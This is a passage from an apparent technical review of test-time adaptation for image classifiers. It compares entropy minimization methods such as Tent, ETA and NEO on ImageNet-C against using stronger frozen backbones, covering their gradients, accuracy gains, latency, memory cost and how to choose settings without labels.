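= −pₖ(log pₖ + H)

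The last line follows because the probabilities sum to 1 and Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ = −H.

With only two classes, and a probability of p for the leading one, the size of this gradient is

p(1 − p) log(p / (1 − p))

With two classes, the entropy gradient is zero at p = 0.5, where neither class leads, peaks at 0.224 when p is about 0.82, and falls towards zero as p approaches 1. With more classes, it also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. The last column below assumes 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, with the remainder spread evenly over the other 999. Real predictions on ImageNet lie between the two columns.

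| Probability of the leading class | Gradient size, two classes | Gradient size, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.097 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is therefore 29 times as large for an image with a confidence of 0.9 as for one with 0.999. With 1,000 classes, it is 59 times as large. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) calls this "reward collapse" and objects that the most reliable predictions have the least influence.

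*Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi et al., 2021) notes that pseudo-labels have the same problem. When a network trains on its own top class as a hard label, the two-class gradient is 1 − p, which is 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.999. The paper's likelihood-ratio loss avoids this because, for two classes, log(p/(1 − p)) is the difference between the logits, so its gradient stays the same size however confident the network is.

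A strong backbone can still learn from the images it classifies with less confidence, and the signal disappears only if its confidence is close to 1 on every image. For example, if a two-class model predicts with 0.999 confidence on 80% of a stream and 0.9 on the rest, the less confident 20% supplies 88% of the total gradient.

This is why calibration matters as well as accuracy. Suppose two backbones each classify 90% of the images correctly, but one has a confidence of 0.9 on every image and the other 0.999. The second gets a gradient about a thirtieth as large, even though it has just as many errors to correct. The small gradient matters little if a backbone is 99.9% confident and also right 99.9% of the time. It matters most when a backbone is confident and often wrong.

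Ma and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They split the entropy into two terms:

H = −Σₖ pₖ zₖ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Minimizing the first term raises the leading logits, and minimizing the second holds them down. In experiments that softened the probabilities in the first term with a temperature, the best temperature was higher for models that were more confident on the test images. The formula predicts this, because softening moves confident predictions back to where the gradient is larger.

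Their other test uses AdaDEM, the method they propose, which rescales the gradient directly. It normalizes the first term's effect so that confident images count for more, and adds a correction that penalizes classes the model predicts too often. The table gives accuracy in percent on the corruptions of ImageNet-C when the model adapts to one corruption at a time.

| Loss | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
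|---|---|---|
| No gradient steps | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Entropy (Tent) | 40.0 | 53.1 |
| Normalization only | 43.7 | 54.0 |
| Class correction only | 44.4 | 58.1 |
| Both (AdaDEM) | 44.8 | 61.5 |

(The ResNet-50 probably already uses re-estimated statistics in the first row, since Niu and colleagues report only 18.0% for a frozen one.)

Normalization alone adds 3.7 points to the ResNet-50 and 0.9 to the ViT, the opposite of what we would expect if fading gradients were the main limit on better backbones. Once the class correction is in place, normalization adds 0.4 points to the ResNet-50 and 3.4 to the ViT. Fading gradients therefore do seem to reduce the ViT's accuracy somewhat, but only after something else has corrected its bias towards a few classes. Two backbones are too few to establish a trend, and neither is accurate enough on these images to give near-certain predictions for most of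 them.

### Corrected minus newly broken predictions

Adaptation changes some predictions from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Let E be the frozen model's error rate. If adaptation corrects a fraction c of the wrong predictions and breaks a fraction b of the right ones, then

absolute gain = cE − b(1 − E)

relative gain = c − b(1 − E)/E

A better backbone has a smaller E, so there are fewer errors to correct and more correct predictions to break. But c and b can also change. The next table uses invented rates for three models on 1,000 images.

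| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected | Newly broken | Net gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 600 | 120 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 60 | 10% |
| Strong | 300 | 90 (30%) | 14 of 700 (2%) | 76 | 25% |
| Very strong | 100 | 30 (30%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 | 12% |

The strong model gains more than the weak one, even though it starts with half as many errors, because adaptation breaks far fewer of its correct predictions. The very strong model gains much less than the strong one, although adaptation fixes errors and breaks correct predictions at the same rates in both. At these rates, adaptation would become harmful if the frozen model's error were below 6.25%. For the very strong model to keep a relative gain of 25%, adaptation could break at most 5 of its 900 correct predictions.

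The absolute gain can't exceed the frozen model's error, so it must approach zero as backbones approach perfect accuracy. The relative gain stays steady only if adaptation also breaks fewer predictions or corrects a larger share of the errors. Presumably one of these happened in Rusak's ImageNet-C experiments, where the relative gain stayed near a fifth across the strong backbones, but the totals don't show which.

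Researchers do measure newly broken predictions. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked the negative flip rate, the fraction of all images that the original model got right and the adapted one gets wrong. In the toy count it equals b(1 − E). They studied methods in which one copy of the network, the student, learns from the predictions of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights normally follow the student's as a slow average:

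θ_teacher ← β θ_teacher + (1 − β) θ_student

With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Errors the student has learned gradually enter the teacher and return to the student as labels. On streams that repeat the test images 20 times, Sójka and colleagues found that the negative flip rate rose in most experiments with this moving teacher but stayed flat when they set β to 1, which fixes the teacher at its original weights.

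The number of broken predictions depends on the network and on how long and how freely it adapts. Better backbones plausibly lose fewer predictions, but Sójka and colleagues didn't test this, because they averaged the flip rate over four methods and didn't compare weak backbones with strong ones.

### How much correct labels matter

Researchers usually expect a strong backbone to lose fewer predictions because it trains on fewer wrong labels. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested how much the labels matter by removing the good ones. They set aside some ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 for evaluation. From the rest, they deleted every image whose true class was among the frozen model's top k guesses, then adapted the model with Tent on what was left.

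| Images removed before adaptation | Accuracy gain on held-out images |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| True class was the top guess | 10.50 points |
| True class was in the top ten | 7.88 points |

About 85% of the gain remained after the images the model initially classified correctly were deleted, so that every starting prediction was wrong. The deleted images made up 45% of the data, and the model was much more confident about them than about the rest. Their average entropy was 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set.

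The correct class doesn't have to be a close second for the model to improve. Chen and colleagues' stress test on misclassified images left this question open, but in Press and colleagues' last result, the model still gained nearly 8 points when the correct class wasn't in the top ten.

Together, the two experiments weaken the argument that strong backbones gain more, but they don't refute it. In Chen's test, Tent made ViT-Base collapse on more than half of the corruptions, so correct predictions may matter more for avoiding collapse than for increasing the gain. Neither experiment varied the strength of the backbone to test this.

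### Clusters that form and then drift

If correct labels aren't essential, lowering entropy must help for some other reason. Press and colleagues propose one based on the embeddings, the feature vectors that enter the classifier. In their account, adaptation first gathers the embeddings of the test images into tighter clusters near those of training images from the same classes. With many more steps, the clusters drift away from the training embeddings, and accuracy falls because the classifier's weights stay fixed.

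They studied this by running Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps. The data came from ImageNet-C and two similar sets of synthetic corruptions, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC. They analyzed 16 broad categories that include about 20% of ImageNet's images, and sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters with k-means.

Two measurements support the account. The silhouette score shows how tight and well separated the clusters are. For one embedding it is

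s = (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂)

where d₁ is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and d₂ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means a distinct cluster. To measure drift, Press and colleagues paired each cluster centre with the average embedding of a class of clean ImageNet validation images, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. They call the average distance between the pairs the shift distance.

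The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and while it was falling. While accuracy was improving, larger rises in the score correlated with larger accuracy gains (0.70). The shift distance changed little at first and then grew. In the later phase, larger increases in the distance correlated with larger accuracy losses (−0.79).

The abstract describes the early phase as embedding test images close to training images, but the measured shift distance changed only "minimally" in that phase and only sometimes decreased. The test images mostly stay near the training images while their clusters tighten. The evidence is also correlational, because Press and colleagues separate the phases by whether accuracy has risen or fallen and don't hold the shift distance fixed to see whether that preserves accuracy.

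Results on long streams fit this account. When Sójka and colleagues repeated ImageNet-C 20 times, Tent averaged 11.1% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 31.4% from re-estimating statistics alone. EATA, which limits changes to important weights, reached 43.3%, although its image filter may explain part of the gain. The drift isn't universal. Press and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tent lost no accuracy after 100 million CIFAR-10 images.

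Press and colleagues compare entropy minimization to the expectation-maximization algorithm, a clustering method. The forward pass assigns images to clusters, and the gradient step moves them closer to their assigned clusters. Such methods need a good starting point. In a small simulation, points converged to the right clusters from a good starting point, but classes got mixed when the starting point was shifted. A strong backbone should provide a better starting point, which would make adaptation safer. It should also leave less to improve, because its clusters are already distinct.

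The second half of that argument has some support. Press and colleagues recorded a network's predictions on 1,000 images, adapted it for 1,000 steps, and counted how many predictions had changed. They adapted it with RDumb, a version of EATA's image filtering that periodically resets the model. On datasets where the network was more accurate before adaptation, the initial clusters were better and fewer predictions changed. The net gain can't exceed the number of changed predictions, so its upper limit falls as the initial accuracy rises.

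That comparison is between datasets for one network. The closest thing to a test on other backbones comes from a formula that Press and colleagues fitted to the ResNet-50:

accuracy = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

Here x is the number of predictions that changed, with more weight on those the network was originally confident about. An x of 100 corresponds to 47% accuracy and an x of 200 to 26%. The same formula was applied to ResNets trained with AugMix or DeepAugment, to a ResNeXt-101, and to the transformers ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T. On a group of ten test sets or domains, the formula's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.1 points for the ResNet-50 and 6.6 for ViT-B/16, which fell to 4.2 after refitting.

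So the transformer's accuracy is also high when few of its predictions change. But the test doesn't measure how many of the changes were corrections, and the unmodified formula can't give an accuracy above about 76%, which is too low for a strong backbone on easy images. Press and colleagues didn't repeat the cluster measurements on any of these networks, so we can only infer whether a strong backbone drifts later than a ResNet-50, or drifts at all.

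### Damaging the source weights

Another approach is to damage a backbone on purpose and see how well it adapts. Sójka and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the pretrained weights, scaled in each layer to the average weight there. They then adapted the damaged networks with four teacher-student methods on 20 repetitions of CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126, a set of images in several styles.

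A weaker source model usually meant lower accuracy after adaptation. Fixing the teacher at its original weights either reduced this dependence or left it unchanged. On CIFAR-10-C and DomainNet-126, for example, it made two of the methods less sensitive to damage to the source model.

The design has the advantage of changing a network's quality without changing its architecture. But random noise in the weights isn't much like having less pretraining data, and these methods learn from a teacher or from pairs of altered images rather than by minimizing entropy alone, as Tent does. Sójka and colleagues also show the results only as graphs and discuss the final accuracy rather than the gain. For example, if one network improves from 40% to 55% and its damaged copy from 20% to 45%, the copy finishes lower but gains more.

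In their comparison of architectures on repeated ImageNet-C, a ResNeXt-50 started at 21.1% accuracy, and the best of eight method variants reached 42.7%. ViT-B/16 started at 39.8%, and its best variant reached 43.5%. They chose the learning rates using the test labels, so these are upper limits for each method. The weaker network gained about 22 points and the stronger one about 4, yet the stronger one still finished ahead. Much of the ResNeXt's gain may come from re-estimating batch normalization statistics, which the ViT doesn't have.

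Sójka and colleagues say that their result agrees with *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), which they summarize as showing that the performance of adaptation methods generally depends heavily on the quality of the source model. Like the noise experiment, this supports starting with a good backbone, but it doesn't show whether a good backbone gains more from adaptation.

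### Does the best frozen model stay best?

A good backbone may still lose its lead if a weaker one adapts better. Kim and colleagues studied how adaptation affects the ranking of more than 30 architectures. For some shifts, accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor predictor of accuracy on shifted ones. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise and on the Camelyon17 hospital images, frozen networks with about 92–95% source accuracy scored anywhere from 10% to 50% on the shifted data. After adaptation with Tent, the two accuracies had a nearly linear relationship.

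The line appears on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kim and colleagues explain it with an earlier theorem about two classes, y = ±1, and linear classifiers. Suppose the features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ on source data, and with mean yαμ and covariance γ²Σ on shifted data. The shift then changes only the scale of the features. For a classifier with weights θ, the source accuracy is

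a_source = Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ))

and the shifted accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(a_shifted) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(a_source)

Every classifier has the same ratio α/γ, so a classifier with higher source accuracy also has higher shifted accuracy. With a ratio of 0.75, close to what Kim and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise, source accuracies of 90% and 95% correspond to shifted accuracies of 83% and 89%. The theorem applies because adaptation makes the features of noisy and clean images differ mainly in scale. It doesn't require the two accuracies to be close. On ImageNet-C with shot noise, they still differed by about 40 points after adaptation.

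This means that the backbone that is best on ordinary images should usually remain the best after adaptation. Kim and colleagues tested that rule with Tent. Picking the architecture with the highest source accuracy gave a result within 0.03 points of the best available on CIFAR-10-C, 0.75 on ImageNet-C, and 0.85 on both ImageNet-R and Camelyon17. The rule worked much less well for picking the learning rate on ImageNet-C, where the result fell 9.7 points short of the best. Kim and colleagues also let each network keep adapting while they measured its source accuracy, so the rule isn't quite about frozen models.

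The frozen model that does best on shifted images can lose its lead after adaptation. If two networks with the same source accuracy start at 10% and 50% on noisy images, and adaptation brings both to about the same accuracy, the weaker one gains about 40 points more. This is another reason the gain would shrink as frozen robustness improves, since part of a large gain comes from the network's poor starting point.

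Kim and colleagues used Tent only on convolutional networks with batch normalization. They adapted vision transformers only with SAR, and the resulting linear trends were stronger than in frozen models but less consistent. In the frozen models, the cosine similarity between the class-average features of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images was 0.69 with batch normalization, 0.79 with no normalization and 0.94 with layer normalization.

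Kim and colleagues suspect that a network with batch normalization stores most of the shift in its statistics, where adaptation can easily remove it. Other networks would spread the shift over all their weights, which makes it smaller in the features but harder to remove. If so, modern backbones would gain less because they have less shift to correct and because gradient steps remove it less easily. The similarities fit this idea, but Kim and colleagues offer it as a conjecture.

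Rusak's results on ImageNet-C agree with the rule, since entropy minimization changed the order of only two of the seven backbones, and those two started 0.2 mCE apart. Chen and colleagues' results on five backbones without batch normalization show the rule's limits. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest accuracy on corrupted images without adaptation, but after Tent it was 11 points behind ViT-Base.

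## Is adaptation worth its cost when a better backbone is available?

On ImageNet-C, a frozen ViT-B/16 is 13 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 adapted with Tent, and both take almost the same time per image. When the backbone can be changed, switching to a stronger one is therefore usually the better first step. Adaptation can still improve the ViT's accuracy a good deal, but it more than doubles the computing time and depends on a learning rate that is hard to choose without labels.

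### What adaptation adds to a forward pass

A frozen model needs only a forward pass, while Tent adds a backward pass and a small parameter update after each batch. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed both in *Tempora*, using a ViT-B/16 on an RTX 4080, a consumer graphics card. A batch of 64 images took 98.5 milliseconds with the frozen model and 230.9 with Tent. Predictions came out equally fast, because Tent predicts before it updates, but the update delayed the next batch by 132 milliseconds. At these speeds, one card could handle about 21 video cameras at 30 frames per second with the frozen model and 9 with Tent.

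Tent updates only 38,400 of the ViT's 86 million parameters, but this doesn't save much computation. Some of those parameters are in the first block, so backpropagation still has to run through all 12 blocks.

The backward pass also needs memory. A frozen model can discard a layer's intermediate values (its activations) once the next layer has used them, whereas backpropagation needs many of them later. For each image, a ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens with 768 channels. Each block has to keep the inputs to its two normalization layers, the queries, keys and values of its attention, the hidden values of its MLP, and the attention weights of its 12 heads. A rough count is

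12 · (9 · 197 · 768 + 12 · 197²) ≈ 21.9 million values

That is 88 MB per image at 32-bit precision and 5.6 GB for a batch of 64, while the model's weights take 0.34 GB. Attention code that recomputes the attention weights instead of storing them would reduce the total to about 4 GB. Smaller batches reduce memory use in proportion, but they make the updates noisier and usually need a lower learning rate.

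Adaptation also has drawbacks that neither measurement captures. The adapted model's prediction for an image depends on the images that came before it, so two devices running the same software can give different predictions for the same image, and tests done before deployment no longer describe the model in use. The original model is easy to restore, though, because a spare copy of the ViT's affine parameters takes only about 150 kB.

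### When late answers don't count

Most papers on adaptation let the next batch wait until the model is ready. Sreeram and colleagues also tested what happens when it doesn't wait. In their strictest rule, batches arrive at fixed intervals. One batch can wait in a buffer, and if another arrives before the model is free, the older one is lost. The score, which they call utility, counts every lost image as an error:

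U = α · a

Here α is the fraction of batches the model answers and a is its accuracy on those batches.

Sreeram and colleagues set their fastest stream to one batch every 105.3 milliseconds, which the frozen ViT-B/16 can just keep up with. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the frozen model processed every batch with 55.5% accuracy. Tent processed only 46.0% of the batches, with 58.7% accuracy on those, so its utility was 0.460 × 58.7 = 27.0%. It would have needed 121% accuracy to match the frozen model. Sreeram and colleagues call this "computational insolvency", meaning that no possible accuracy could make up for the lost time.

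Slower streams leave more time for adaptation. The table shows utility in percent for Tent and for ETA, which takes about as long as Tent but skips unreliable and redundant images.

| Time between batches | Frozen | Tent | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 ms | 55.5 | 27.0 | 28.8 |
| 150 ms | 55.5 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| 211 ms | 55.5 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| 301 ms | 55.5 | 60.0 | 68.4 |

With 211 milliseconds between batches, ETA beats the frozen model by 7 points even though it still misses some batches. Tent beats the frozen model only when it misses none. Adaptation therefore has little practical downside for a user whose graphics card is half idle, but someone with a fully loaded card would have to buy more than twice the hardware.

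Counting lost images as errors is harsh. An earlier protocol by Alfarra and colleagues has a second copy of the model classify the batches that the adapting copy misses. If a frozen copy did this at the fastest rate, overall accuracy would be about 57%, slightly above the 55.5% of the frozen model alone. But this requires running two models at once, which a fully loaded card can't do.

Small details of the rule, such as whether it includes a buffer, also affect the results. Without the buffer, a model that finishes just after a batch arrives has to wait for the next one. In a ResNet-50 test, re-estimating the batch-normalization statistics took 41 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 39.9 milliseconds between batches. The model processed 97% of the batches with the buffer and only 50% without it.

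### Slower users and fixed budgets

Sreeram and colleagues tried two gentler rules. In one, the user sends the next batch as soon as the last answer arrives, so the model never misses any, but late answers lose value. If d is the extra delay, λ the frozen model's normal response time and T the user's patience, an answer keeps the fraction

κ = 1 / (1 + d/(T − λ))

of its value. It is worth half when the total wait reaches T. With T at 200 milliseconds, Tent's score on the ViT was 25.8%. At one second it was 52.6%, and only at two seconds did it narrowly pass the frozen model, at 56.3% compared with 55.5%.

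The other rule limits the total extra time, however the delays are spread. The model adapts until the budget runs out, then keeps its current parameters for the rest of the stream. Each corruption has 781 batches, which would take 82 seconds at the reference rate of 105.3 milliseconds per batch. With 10 extra seconds, enough to adapt on about 80 batches, ETA reached 64.9%, compared with 68.4% when it adapted on the whole stream. ETA therefore got almost three quarters of its gain for about 12% more time, which seems the most useful result for anyone deploying a strong backbone.

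Tent gained much less from a short budget. It reached 56.9% with 10 seconds and 59.5% with 40.

Stopping early works less well for batch-normalized networks. When Tent adapted a ResNet-50 for one second and then stopped, accuracy on the remaining images fell to 0.1%. Tent had discarded the original normalization statistics, and 18 batches weren't enough to build reliable new averages. A ViT doesn't have such statistics, so it can't fail this way. In a test on four corruptions, keeping the original statistics prevented the collapse for ETA.

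These timings depend on the hardware, and each experiment ran with only one random seed, but the large differences in speed are much bigger than any likely variation between runs.

### NEO corrects the features without a gradient

A layer-normalized network has no stored statistics to re-estimate, but it still has an average that can shift. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, correct the features just before the classifier. They keep a running mean μ of these features over all test images so far and subtract it from each new feature vector h(x):

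y = θ(h(x) − μ)

where θ is the classifier. The method needs no gradient, learning rate or stored activations. On the ViT-B/16 it added 0.3 milliseconds per batch.

Subtracting the mean helps only if the features of clean images average to roughly zero, because otherwise it would remove something the classifier needs. Murphy and colleagues derive this near-zero average from neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of a fully trained network form one tight cluster per class, with the clusters arranged symmetrically around zero. The derivation also assumes balanced classes. Public ViTs may not meet these conditions, so the measurements matter more than the proof.

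Between features of the same images with and without Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity was −0.44 for the raw features and 0.49 after subtracting the mean, nearly as high as the 0.51 from subtracting the true average shift. But accuracy on the noisy images rose only from 57.0% to 57.7%, so most of the shift evidently didn't affect the classifier's decisions. The shift did affect decisions on low-contrast images, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%.

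In the tests by Sreeram and colleagues, NEO scored 59.2% on ImageNet-C at every stream speed because it is fast enough to process every image. Nearly half of its 3.7-point average gain came from one corruption, contrast.

Tent is only slightly better when time is unlimited, averaging 60.0%, because its accuracy on fog fell from 65.7% to 2.4%. Over the other 14 corruptions it averaged 64.1%, compared with 58.3% for NEO and 54.8% for the frozen model. Gradient steps therefore correct errors that shifting the mean can't, as long as they don't make the model collapse.

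NEO does best when there are few images. Murphy and colleagues adapted a ViT-Base on 512 images per corruption and got 59.2% accuracy with NEO and 56.3% with Tent. On ImageNet-R, accuracy was 59.2% without adaptation, 59.4% with Tent and 60.3% with NEO, though these differences are about as large as the measurement uncertainty. NEO achieved nearly its full gain on ImageNet-C with one batch of 64 images, and adapting on images from a single class improved accuracy on the other 999 classes by over 3 points.

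This makes NEO a natural control for entropy minimization on modern backbones, just as re-estimation is for batch-normalized ones. If a method that needs more compute can't beat NEO, its gradient steps probably aren't worth taking.

### Choosing a learning rate without labels

The accuracies above use settings that each method's inventors had already found. Someone with a new backbone or a new kind of image has to find their own settings, and without labels they can't measure which work best.

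Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tried several ways to choose. For Tent, they ran eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, then picked one by each of these rules:

- Source accuracy picks the setting whose adapted model still does best on labelled images from the original data.
- Another dataset uses the setting that worked best on a different labelled benchmark.
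- Lowest entropy picks the model that is most confident on the test images.
- Consistency picks the model whose predictions change least when the images are altered.
- Neighbourhood density picks the model whose features form the densest groups with similar predictions.

They also tried choosing with 100 labelled test images and with all the test labels, the second of which gives an upper limit. The table shows average percent accuracy across CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and DomainNet-126. The frozen models average 44.2%.

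| Rule | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 48.3 | 50.9 | 48.9 |
| 100 test labels | 47.5 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Another dataset | 48.0 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| Source accuracy | 46.7 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| Consistency | 47.1 | 46.7 | 47.7 |
| Neighbourhood density | 42.8 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Lowest entropy | 16.4 | 13.5 | 47.3 |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy works very badly for Tent and EATA because they already minimize entropy. A collapsed model has almost no entropy, so this rule tends to pick the runs that failed. Choosing by consistency works better because these methods don't optimize it directly, although a model that gives every image the same label is also perfectly consistent.

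EATA can perform best of the three methods, but it also has more settings to get wrong. It beats Tent by 2.6 points when its settings are tuned on all the test labels, but loses by 1.8 points when they come from another dataset. A published ranking based on the best settings may therefore not hold for someone who has no labels.

MEMO is the only gradient method of the six tested that stays within 2 points of its best result under every rule. It starts again from the original model for each image, which limits the damage from a bad learning rate to a single step. But tuning each image separately is slow. MEMO took 38 times as long as Tent on ImageNet-C, and with CLIP, 20 TPT steps took 15 times as long as one.

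The networks in these tests were a ResNet-50 and a small ResNeXt, adapted in batches of 10. Such small batches make batch normalization less stable, so a strong ViT may tolerate them better. Rusak's results with the Instagram-pretrained network suggest this, but a ViT collapsed on fog with Tent's default settings.

### Long streams and periodic resets

Settings that work on a short stream can fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the test images ten times, Tent's accuracy with settings chosen on another dataset fell from 59.6% to 28.7% on CIFAR-100-C and from 38.9% to 20.2% on ImageNet-R, where the frozen model scored 36.2%. The best settings still gave 60.4% and 38.9%, so the longer stream mainly made accuracy more sensitive to the choice of settings.

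Contrastive learning didn't solve this either. AdaContrast, which trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of an image, almost matched its upper limit when tuned by source accuracy. But on the longer CIFAR-100-C stream, its accuracy dropped from 64.4% to 49.5% even with the best settings.

RDumb, the periodic-reset method that Press and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compromise between never resetting and resetting after every image. The model can learn from many images with the same kind of damage, and each reset clears any errors it has accumulated.

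The interval between resets is another setting to choose. In Niu and colleagues' experiment with Gaussian noise, a group-normalized ResNet-50 began to collapse after about 120 batches, so a reset every 1,000 batches would have come far too late. Very frequent resets throw away most of what the model learns. Resets also limit how long the effects of a badly chosen learning rate last, but they don't make that learning rate work.

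### Spending the time on a better backbone

Sreeram and colleagues timed ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on the same graphics card, so the comparison is nearly matched. The table gives the time for a batch of 64 images and the accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with no time limit.

| Backbone | At test time | Time per batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Frozen | 38.7 ms | 18.2% |
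| ResNet-50 | Statistics re-estimation | 41.1 ms | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50 | CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Frozen | 98.5 ms | 55.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | NEO | 98.8 ms | 59.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Tent | 230.9 ms | 60.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ETA | 230.4 ms | 68.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | ZeroSiam | 331.6 ms | 67.8% |

Adapting a ResNet-50 with Tent and running a frozen ViT both take about 98 milliseconds per batch, but the ViT is 12.6 points more accurate. It also beats the ResNet-50 adapted with CMF, the most accurate method tested on that network, even though CMF takes over 60% longer. The ViT needs more memory for its weights, but because it is frozen, it doesn't have to store activations and cannot collapse.

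The comparison matches only running time. The two backbones differ in architecture and size, and perhaps in training data, so the result shows that adaptation was a poor substitute for this particular upgrade, not that it is inefficient in general.

Adaptation looks better after the upgrade. ETA removes 29% of the ViT's errors but takes 2.3 times as much computing time. A frozen model would need more than 68.4% accuracy within 230 milliseconds to be the better choice. ViT-L, the next standard size, has about 3.6 times as many parameters as ViT-Base, so it would probably take longer than that.

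CLIP allows a rougher comparison. Its ViT-L/14 needs about 4.7 times as much computation as its ViT-B/16, estimated from parameter and patch counts, while CMF took 3.7 times as long as the frozen model on Sreeram's ViT. In Döbler and colleagues' tests, the frozen ViT-L/14 had an average error of 29.1%, compared with 36.3% for a ViT-B/16 adapted with CMF. The larger model needs somewhat more computation, but not enough to explain its advantage on natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, for example, its error is 29.3%, compared with 49.6% for the adapted smaller model. On EuroSAT, however, the adapted smaller model has the lower error.

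Robust training can give a better backbone without adding time per image, because the extra computation happens once, during training. In Rusak's experiments, frozen networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did about as well as adapted networks with standard training.

Accuracy may sometimes improve without extra computation. On these corruptions, Sreeram's frozen ViT-Base was almost 26 points more accurate than Niu and colleagues', whereas Tent added 18 points to the weaker model. The choice of weights and the image preprocessing are therefore worth checking before adding a backward pass.

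Upgrading the backbone first also doesn't rule out adapting it later. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the backbone with the best ordinary accuracy will usually still be the best after adaptation with Tent.

### When a better backbone isn't an option

Often the backbone can't be replaced. A larger one may not fit on the device, or a company may have tuned a model for its own task and no longer have the data. That company can't retrain, and a public model with better ImageNet scores hasn't been trained for that task.

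The shift may also be unknown until deployment. Robust augmentation is the better choice for noise and fog that developers can anticipate, but Sreeram and colleagues argue that no training set can cover every combination of conditions, and give the example of an orange haze from wildfires. Adaptation can respond to such a change within minutes if the haze lasts long enough and affects most images in a similar way.

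In these cases, adapting the model briefly and then freezing it avoids many of the drawbacks. The extra computing time stops, and the model's answers no longer depend on which images came before. The owner can also test the frozen model before relying on it. A hundred labelled images are enough to detect a collapse and help choose a learning rate, but accuracy measured on so few is uncertain by about 5 points either way, which is too much to confirm a gain of 1 or 2 points. If conditions change again, the owner has to repeat the process from the original weights.
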